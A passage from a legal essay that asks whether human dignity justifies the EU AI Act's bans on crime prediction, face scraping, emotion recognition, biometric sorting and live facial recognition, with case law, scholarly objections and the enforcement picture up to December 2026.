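But the presumption of innocence normally protects people against a particular accusation. The EU's directive on the right applies only once someone is a suspect or an accused person, and predicting that someone will commit a crime does not accuse them of having committed one. The Commission acknowledges this difficulty, writing that the AI Act concerns the right "indirectly" and applies at an earlier stage than the directive.

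Dignity can fill this gap because it does not depend on an accusation. The hijackers in the airliner case had chosen their course and could break it off, and this counted against them. A man whom software flags because of his birthplace and his car has chosen no such course. Treating him as a danger anyway denies that he decides for himself whether to commit a crime. In a starker example from the Commission, a police department rates children as future violent offenders partly because a sibling or friend has a high score. The dignity objection would remain even if the predictions were accurate, whereas complaints about error and bias weaken as the software improves.

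Dignity adds to the case for the ban on crime prediction, but it does not explain where the ban stops. A profile based mostly on birthplace and debts may be lawful if it includes one substantial fact, although most of the objection still applies. German constitutional law reached a similar boundary by a different route. In the Hesse police software case, the Federal Constitutional Court based the requirement of an identifiable danger on the right to informational self-determination.

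### Scraping, emotion recognition and biometric sorting

Article 5(1)(e) forbids AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or surveillance footage. The usual example is Clearview AI, an American company that collected photographs this way and charged clients to search them. Recital 43 justifies the ban on the grounds that such scraping adds to the "feeling of mass surveillance" and can lead to gross violations of rights, including privacy. The Commission also cites data protection and the right to remain anonymous, but not dignity.

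The text of this ban has no exceptions, unlike the other three biometric bans, but it does not cover collecting faces to train an image generator or old databases that nobody expands. The ban hardly needs a dignity argument, because the Commission already considers such scraping unlawful under data protection law. There is still a fair one, which is that scraping turns people's faces into raw material without asking them.

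Article 5(1)(f) prohibits AI systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In recital 44, lawmakers doubt the science because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. They also cite the risk of discrimination and the power of employers and schools. In paragraph 241 of the Guidelines, the Commission also names the rights to privacy, human dignity and freedom of thought.

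Dignity applies naturally to emotion recognition at work. An employee who smiles at a rude customer can still keep her anger to herself. If software reports that anger to her manager, she loses control over something she chose not to show, and she can hardly refuse if she needs the job. The Commission accordingly reads the exceptions narrowly. An employer may not use such a system to detect burnout, but may use one to measure stress in someone who works with dangerous machines.

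Under the Guidelines, a call centre may not track anger in its employees' voices but may track it in its customers' voices. Unequal power explains some of this difference, but dignity does not, since customers have as much dignity as employees. García Majado goes further and finds the ban's limited scope hard to justify even on lawmakers' own reasons. The software is just as unreliable in other settings, and the imbalance of power is even greater in policing and migration, where Parliament had also wanted the ban to apply.

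The biometric sorting ban in Article 5(1)(g) has the clearest link to dignity of the four, but that link appears only outside the operative text. The ban covers systems that use people's biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. Recital 30 says little more than that such systems should be prohibited. In paragraph 272 of the Guidelines, the Commission restored Parliament's phrase that these systems "violate human dignity".

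A system of this kind infers a person's beliefs or sexual orientation from their face or voice, regardless of what the person says. The ban even covers systems that are only claimed to detect religion from a face, which suggests that accuracy is not the main concern. A European legislature also has historical reasons to object to officials or companies sorting people by race and belief.

The list of traits is nevertheless shorter than one would expect if the ban rested on dignity. Parliament's version included gender, disability and citizenship status, which the Act leaves out. The ban covers a system that infers race from a voice but not one that sorts people by skin colour. It also exempts labelling lawfully acquired biometric data and categorising such data in law enforcement. AlgorithmWatch reads this as exempting the police from the ban. The Commission describes a narrower exception,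 for uses such as filtering seized images of child abuse by age or scars to identify victims.

### Live facial recognition

Article 5(1)(h) forbids the use of real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- finding particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing persons;
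- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
- locating or identifying a suspect in one of 16 categories of serious crime, if national law sets a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Companies may still sell the technology, but the police may use it under the exceptions only after their member state passes a law allowing such use. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and obtain permission from a court or independent authority. In an emergency they may start without permission if they apply for it within 24 hours. They may search only for specifically targeted individuals, within limits of time and place.

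The reasons given in recital 32 are that live identification may affect the private life of much of the population, create a feeling of constant surveillance, deter people from assembling and produce biased errors. Dignity is not among these reasons, and the Commission does not add it.

A dignity argument against live facial recognition is still possible. The camera measures every passing face and compares it with a database. The people walking by have done nothing to attract attention, take no part in the process and have no practical way to opt out. They become items to check, which resembles the German court's 1969 description of a person treated as a thing open to inspection from every side. The 1983 judges' worry that people will try not to stand out also applies, particularly at demonstrations.

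When police use one camera for one evening, defenders of facial recognition can argue persuasively that the software finds no match for most passers-by, so the police learn nothing about them. They can add that an officer with a photograph at a ticket barrier also looks at every face. The argument is much weaker for a permanent network, which could follow someone from home to a clinic and on to a political meeting, and would produce something very like the personality profile that the Court described in 1983.

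The police also have serious reasons for wanting exceptions. Andrea Jelinek, then chair of the European Data Protection Board, acknowledged in *EDPD PR 7 of 16 May 2022* the benefit of quickly identifying suspects of serious crimes, but insisted on necessity and proportionality. The Commission gives the examples of a kidnapper moving a child by car and an attacker who has killed 12 people at a Christmas market and may have escaped by train. Dignity partly supports the police's case here, because traffickers and kidnappers treat people as objects and the state has a duty to protect their victims. It is less certain how much the cameras would help. Kuhlmann, in *Government Use of Facial Recognition Technologies under European Law*, notes that European authorities are deploying facial recognition despite a lack of independent evidence for the promised gains in safety.

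Parliament initially rejected all the exceptions. After the committee vote, Computer Weekly quoted Ella Jakubowska of EDRi praising members for choosing "dignity over dystopia". The full Parliament then adopted its position on the whole Act on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions (Law Society of Ireland, *EU ban for AI social-scoring and biometric profiling*, 2023). It wanted to ban everyone, not only the police, from using live identification in public places. It also wanted to ban identification from recorded footage, except to prosecute serious crimes with a court's permission (Pingen, *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*, 2023). Parliament still did not mention dignity in its recital on live identification, but it did add that the technology gives those who deploy it "a position of uncontrollable power".

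The final text restored the three exceptions and again limited the ban to law enforcement. Parliament's resistance may have had some effect on the details, since the exception for suspects is narrower than in the 2021 proposal. The suspected offence must now carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three, and an annexed list of 16 categories replaced a reference to 32 offences. However, the exception for missing children now also covers missing adults.

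The effect of the compromise can be seen at a festival, where the Commission says the police may not compare all visitors with a general watchlist in the hope of catching someone. If they have a photograph of a man wanted for drug trafficking, and reason to believe he will attend, they may be allowed to look for him. During the festival, this makes little difference to the other visitors, because the camera has to scan their faces in both cases. The Act limits how often and how long the police may do this, and whom they may look for.

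Other rules govern facial recognition outside law enforcement. García Majado notes that Spain's data protection authority penalised the supermarket chain Mercadona for using it to keep out people with restraining orders. Article 5 does not ban identification from recorded footage, although the Act classes it as high-risk and sets extra conditions for the police. The Commission considers identification to be later rather than live roughly once the person has probably left the place. The ban therefore does not apply if the police film a demonstrator in the afternoon and identify her that evening, although the fear of being identified later could deter her from attending just as much as the fear of live identification.

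## Is human dignity too vague to justify banning a technology?

Dignity offers some support for nearly every ban in Article 5, but it seldom explains a ban's limits. Sceptics say this is because the word means too little to settle anything. Most of their objections predate the AI Act and come from medical ethics and constitutional law, where people have invoked dignity both for and against practices such as assisted suicide.

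### Does the word add anything?

In a 2003 *British Medical Journal* editorial titled "Dignity is a useless concept", the American bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued that medical ethics could drop the term "dignity" and lose nothing. Appeals to dignity in medicine, she wrote, are either slogans or vague restatements of something more precise. For instance, people who demand a right to die with dignity usually want doctors to respect a patient's wish to refuse treatment. The principle of respect for persons already covered this, since it requires informed consent and confidentiality and forbids discrimination and abuse.

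Deleting the word "dignity" from the case for the AI Act's prohibitions works for the manipulation ban, which lawmakers explained in recital 29 by autonomy and free choice. It works less well for social scoring. A resident whom the city has marked down for late library books can still choose freely what to do. Her complaint is that the city has ranked her below her neighbours as a person. Macklin could answer that respect for persons covers this too, since it forbids discrimination. But a principle that protects choice, privacy and equal standing is about as broad as dignity, so the disagreement is then mostly about what to call it.

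The human rights lawyer Christopher McCrudden raised a different difficulty in 2008, after comparing how courts around the world use the term. The courts agree only that every human being has an intrinsic worth, that others must respect it, and that the state exists for the individual rather than the reverse. They disagree about which treatment is incompatible with that worth, so McCrudden concluded that dignity gives judges no common basis for deciding cases. The Italian legal scholar di Carpegna Brivio (2026), in *Human Dignity and Quantified Self*, calls the concept "both central and elusive" and reports four competing readings of it. Two of them are a dignified way of acting and a right to be treated with dignity. A rule based on dignified conduct may restrict the people whom the right protects.

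The vagueness of dignity is a serious problem for a court that has to decide a case on dignity alone, but less of one for a legislature. "Public health" is vague too, but a shopkeeper can find out which tobacco advertisements are illegal by reading the statute. Similarly, a company can learn from Article 5(1)(e) that it may not build a facial recognition database by untargeted scraping, without having to define dignity. Much of the uncertainty companies face comes from the Act's operative text. In *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act*, a submission from an Irish research centre, Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) ask what counts as a "subliminal technique" or a "purposefully manipulative" one. Both questions would remain even if the recitals did not mention dignity.

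Still, lawmakers need a reason to ban one practice and allow another, and "intrinsic worth" gives them little help. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives the idea more content in *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2012). Dignity used to mean high rank, such as a duke's or a bishop's, which others had to acknowledge. Waldron argues that modern law has extended that rank to everyone. For example, even an unpopular defendant gets a hearing and may answer the evidence, and the law assumes that people can apply its rules to their own conduct.

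This gives a fairly definite question to ask about an AI system: does it take away people's standing to answer for themselves? A welfare office does this when it stops a family's payments because of a score and listens to them only afterwards, but not when it uses the score to decide whom to visit.

Di Carpegna Brivio describes a "new medievalism", something like Waldron's history in reverse, in which software sorts people into statistical classes, the class determines which opportunities they get, and people adapt to what is normal for their class. In a 2024 article on algorithmic discrimination, Carsten Orwat similarly connects dignity with the way such systems judge individuals by generalising from groups. Both accounts explain well what is wrong with social scoring, but they are less useful for deciding how much of it to forbid, because an insurer that charges young drivers more is also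 generalising from a group, and the Act does not prohibit that. Waldron's account is little help with the companion chatbot, because the lonely customer has not been denied a hearing.

Another way to give dignity content is to start from its violations. People who cannot agree on a theory of human worth can agree that slavery and torture deny it, and can then ask how closely a new practice resembles these clear cases. The Charter's first chapter, "Dignity", has roughly this structure. Article 1 states the general principle, and the articles that follow protect life and integrity and ban torture and slavery. Article 3 also prohibits a technology, the reproductive cloning of human beings. The drafters evidently did not think dignity too vague to justify such a ban, although they specified exactly what they were banning.

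The method works best when a new case closely resembles a clear one. Making sexual images of a woman against her will is recognisably degrading, with or without AI. Scanning every face at a festival to find one suspect doesn't closely resemble any of the clear cases, so someone who opposes it needs a further argument. In a 2023 article mapping the uses of dignity in debates about AI, Sue Anne Teo accordingly asked how useful the concept is for particular problems, as well as what it means.

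### People as objects of the law

A narrower complaint is that the object formula seems to assume what it is supposed to prove. It forbids treating a person as a *mere* object, but distinguishing mere use from acceptable use requires already knowing how the person ought to be treated.

The Federal Constitutional Court conceded much of this in its wiretapping decision of December 1970. Two years earlier, parliament had amended the Basic Law to allow secret surveillance of letters and telephone calls to protect the state. A statute could now exempt the authorities from telling the people concerned, and could replace court review with review by a body appointed by parliament. The judges had to decide whether the amendment affected the principles of Article 1, which the eternity clause protects.

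The majority wrote that the formula can only indicate the direction in which to look for violations. They reasoned that people are quite often mere objects of circumstances and of the law, which they must obey whatever their interests. Treatment violates dignity only if it also calls into question in principle that the person is a subject, or shows an arbitrary disregard for human dignity. On that basis they upheld the amendment, but required the authorities to inform people afterwards, once this no longer endangered the purpose of the surveillance. Three judges dissented because they thought secret surveillance without access to a court did turn people into objects of state power.

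The 1970 test is still somewhat circular because it does not define a subject, though later judges have partly filled that gap. In the hijacked airliner case, the Court again asked whether the state was denying people's status as subjects, but it did not look for contempt, and a minister who orders a plane shot down may have good motives. In a 2004 case on bugging homes, the Court derived from dignity a core area of private life in which the state may not listen at all. If the police overhear a couple's intimate conversation, they must stop recording and delete what they have. That rule is clear enough for an officer to follow, but nobody could have derived it from the words "mere object", and German judges took decades to reach it.

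The 1970 test makes some of the AI cases easier. Taxpayers whose returns are checked for errors are objects of the law in the harmless sense. A man whom police software flags because of his birthplace and his car is in a worse position, since his conduct did not cause the result and cannot change it. But the test does not resolve the dispute over live facial recognition, where people disagree about whether a brief scan denies anyone's status as a subject.

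### When the person agrees

Dignity and autonomy can also conflict. Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, earned money in discotheques by letting customers throw him a short distance onto an air bed while he wore protective clothing. In 1991 the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, a town near Paris, banned the show. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, upheld the ban in 1995. It treated respect for human dignity as part of public order, so the mayor could intervene even though Wackenheim had agreed to the act.

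Wackenheim complained to the United Nations Human Rights Committee that the ban was discriminatory and had deprived him of his livelihood. He argued that there was no work for people like him and that dignity consists in having a job. In 2002 the Committee found no discrimination and accepted that France had acted to protect public order, which included considerations of dignity. Like the German court in *Omega*, the French judges used dignity to overrule a willing adult. Anyone who values dignity mainly as a protection for individuals has reason to worry about how far that reasoning could extend.

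EU lawmakers departed from this example when they banned AI-made intimate images. The final text, as quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), exempts material made with the person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent for that generation or manipulation". An adult performer may therefore license her likeness for explicit scenes. A legislature following the French reasoning could have banned this too, on the ground that such images degrade the performer or people in general.

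The wording is demanding and largely follows the definition of consent in EU data protection law. If a model signed a contract three years ago allowing "any digital use" of her photographs, a company that relied on it to generate nudes would probably break the law, because she never agreed to those particular images. A woman who says yes because her partner threatens to leave has hardly consented freely. These conditions protect people by establishing what they really want, so the charge of paternalism has little force here.

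The objection has more force against the ban on emotion recognition at work, which has exceptions for medical and safety reasons but none for consent. An employee cannot let software read her mood in return for a bonus, even if she would gladly do so. One defence of the ban is that such consent is often not very meaningful. Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Data as a Human Right*, argue that people cannot realistically judge what later happens to their data, and they propose red lines that "nominal consent" cannot remove. Another defence is that her consent affects her colleagues, because once half the office has accepted the software, the manager will suspect the rest of hiding something.

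Neither defence depends on the French court's idea of dignity, because both rest on doubts about whether the choice is free or affects only the person who makes it. Wackenheim, by contrast, knew exactly what he was agreeing to and went to the United Nations to try to keep doing it.

### An inviolable principle with exceptions

If nothing can justify violating dignity, it is an odd basis for bans that apply only above a threshold of significant harm or that make exceptions for police looking for a suspect. The Future of Privacy Forum points to a larger gap, the Act's exclusion of systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, although a product sold to both the police and an intelligence service is still covered. García Majado reads the Act's territorial scope as also excluding exports, so a company could supply customers abroad with systems it may not sell in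 Europe, even though a principle about the worth of every human being should protect people abroad too.

Lewis and colleagues observe that recital 48 lists the right to human dignity among the rights that high-risk systems can harm. The Act still allows those systems under conditions, so it sometimes bans a system because it endangers dignity and sometimes only requires safeguards. García Majado describes Article 5 as an irrebuttable presumption that the listed practices have no acceptable use, and thinks lawmakers should have explained why the same technology faces a ban in one setting and a proportionality test in another.

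In paragraph 57 of the Guidelines, the European Commission asks for the bans to be read narrowly. By contrast, the Court of Justice interpreted "embryo" broadly in *Brüstle* (2011), a case about stem cell patents. The EU's biotechnology directive excludes patents on certain uses of human embryos, and the Court reasoned that lawmakers had wanted to rule out any patent that could affect respect for human dignity.

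The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem, because an inventor who loses a patent pays no penalty, whereas a company that breaks Article 5 risks a very large fine and should be able to foresee it. That argument is good when an authority wants to impose a fine, but weaker when it only wants the practice to stop. The Court of Justice could also reasonably decline to follow paragraph 57, which does not bind it.

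Defenders of the Act answer the charge of mismatch by arguing that the bans are a minimum. They say lawmakers banned a few practices that nobody should have to challenge case by case, and left everything else to the rest of the law. The operative text supports them, since Article 5(8) preserves prohibitions that apply when an AI practice infringes other EU law. The Commission also accepts that a system outside the bans may still be unlawful because it fails to respect fundamental rights.

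According to Mondaq's *Analysis of work related stress using AI*, for example, Italy's data protection authority ruled in May 2026 on a start-up's plug-in that analysed employees' messages to measure their stress and could give employers an aggregated report. The authority relied primarily on Italy's Privacy Code. The Commission reads the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition as limited to biometric data such as faces and voices, so software that analyses only the wording of messages falls outside it. An employee has the same interest in keeping her feelings to herself whether software analyses her face or her messages.

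The EU may later adopt further rules on manipulation that causes no significant harm. Pliauškaitė reports in *Notes from the IAPP Europe* that on 11 November 2026 the EU proposed a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that would cover addictive design, unfair personalisation and deceptive interfaces. The law might eventually help the chatbot customer who loses only 15 euros a month.

But the Charter fills the gaps unevenly. It binds member states only when they implement EU law, and the Court of Justice has not settled whether someone can rely on Article 1 directly against a company. Lewis and colleagues expect authorities to weigh every right except privacy against the free movement of AI systems, because the Act rests mainly on the EU's power over the internal market. This seems wrong for the listed practices, since lawmakers have already done the weighing and a banned system has no free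 movement to protect. Their argument is stronger for practices outside the list, where dignity would be one weighty interest among several, much as it was in *Omega*.

It also matters who does the weighing. In another 2024 article, on risk regulation, Orwat and colleagues use dignity as an example of a value so ambiguous that applying it requires political choices. The Act leaves many of these choices to companies and standards bodies for high-risk systems, but elected lawmakers made most of them for the bans, in public and after about three years of argument. If dignity is vague, that seems a reason to have a legislature draw the lines, even if they are untidy.

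### Two international texts

Other lawmakers have written much looser rules from the same principle. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Article 7 requires each party to adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy throughout the life of an AI system. The convention does not specify the measures or ban any practice. Article 16 only requires parties to assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban. Parties also have considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies, and they need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security.

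The European Commission signed the convention for the EU on the first day, but the convention binds only signatories that ratify it. It takes effect three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe.

UNESCO is more specific in its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its 193 member states adopted in November 2021. It says that people who interact with AI systems should never be "objectified", a word close to Dürig's formula, and that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Its position on surveillance goes further than the AI Act. UNESCO could be this categorical because the recommendation is not binding. Governments are expected to report on what they have done about it, but there is no penalty if they do nothing.

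### Enforcement and court decisions up to December 2026

National authorities have been able to enforce the original bans since August 2025. Some of the banned practices had already led to penalties under data protection law. For example, the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI 30.5 million euros in 2024 over its database of faces. A year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found no announced enforcement or other regulatory action under Article 5 itself.

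Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, has since completed its first inspections for prohibited practices, in telemarketing among other sectors, as it announced in September (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Even in a small country, several authorities share the work. The agency is responsible for manipulation, exploitation, social scoring, face scraping and emotion recognition, according to its guidance, *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. The data protection authority handles crime prediction and biometric sorting, and the courts' administration also has a share. Ireland's bill of February 2026 would divide enforcement of the bans among the central bank, the workplace relations commission, the media regulator and the data protection commission.

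At EU level, attention has been elsewhere. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of the rules. Such incidents seem to fall under other parts of the Act. When the Commission questioned Google, Apple and Meta about nudification apps on 2 December, the day the ban on intimate images took effect, it acted under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as Stanciuc reports.

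Courts have said little on this question so far. *Real-life application of AI Actu in practice*, an article by the Czech law firm Dostupný advokát, describes a decision on biometric identification that explicitly relies on recital 35. Lawmakers explained in that recital why a court or independent authority must approve each police use of live identification, but did not mention dignity.

As of early December 2026, no published decision applying Article 5 appears to have depended on human dignity. The bodies in charge are mostly market regulators, which don't need to argue about human worth if they can show significant harm or an unrelated source of data. Dignity is more likely to come up when a company disputes what one of the conditions means, such as whether cutting off a benefit was "disproportionate", and a national court refers the question to the Court of Justice.
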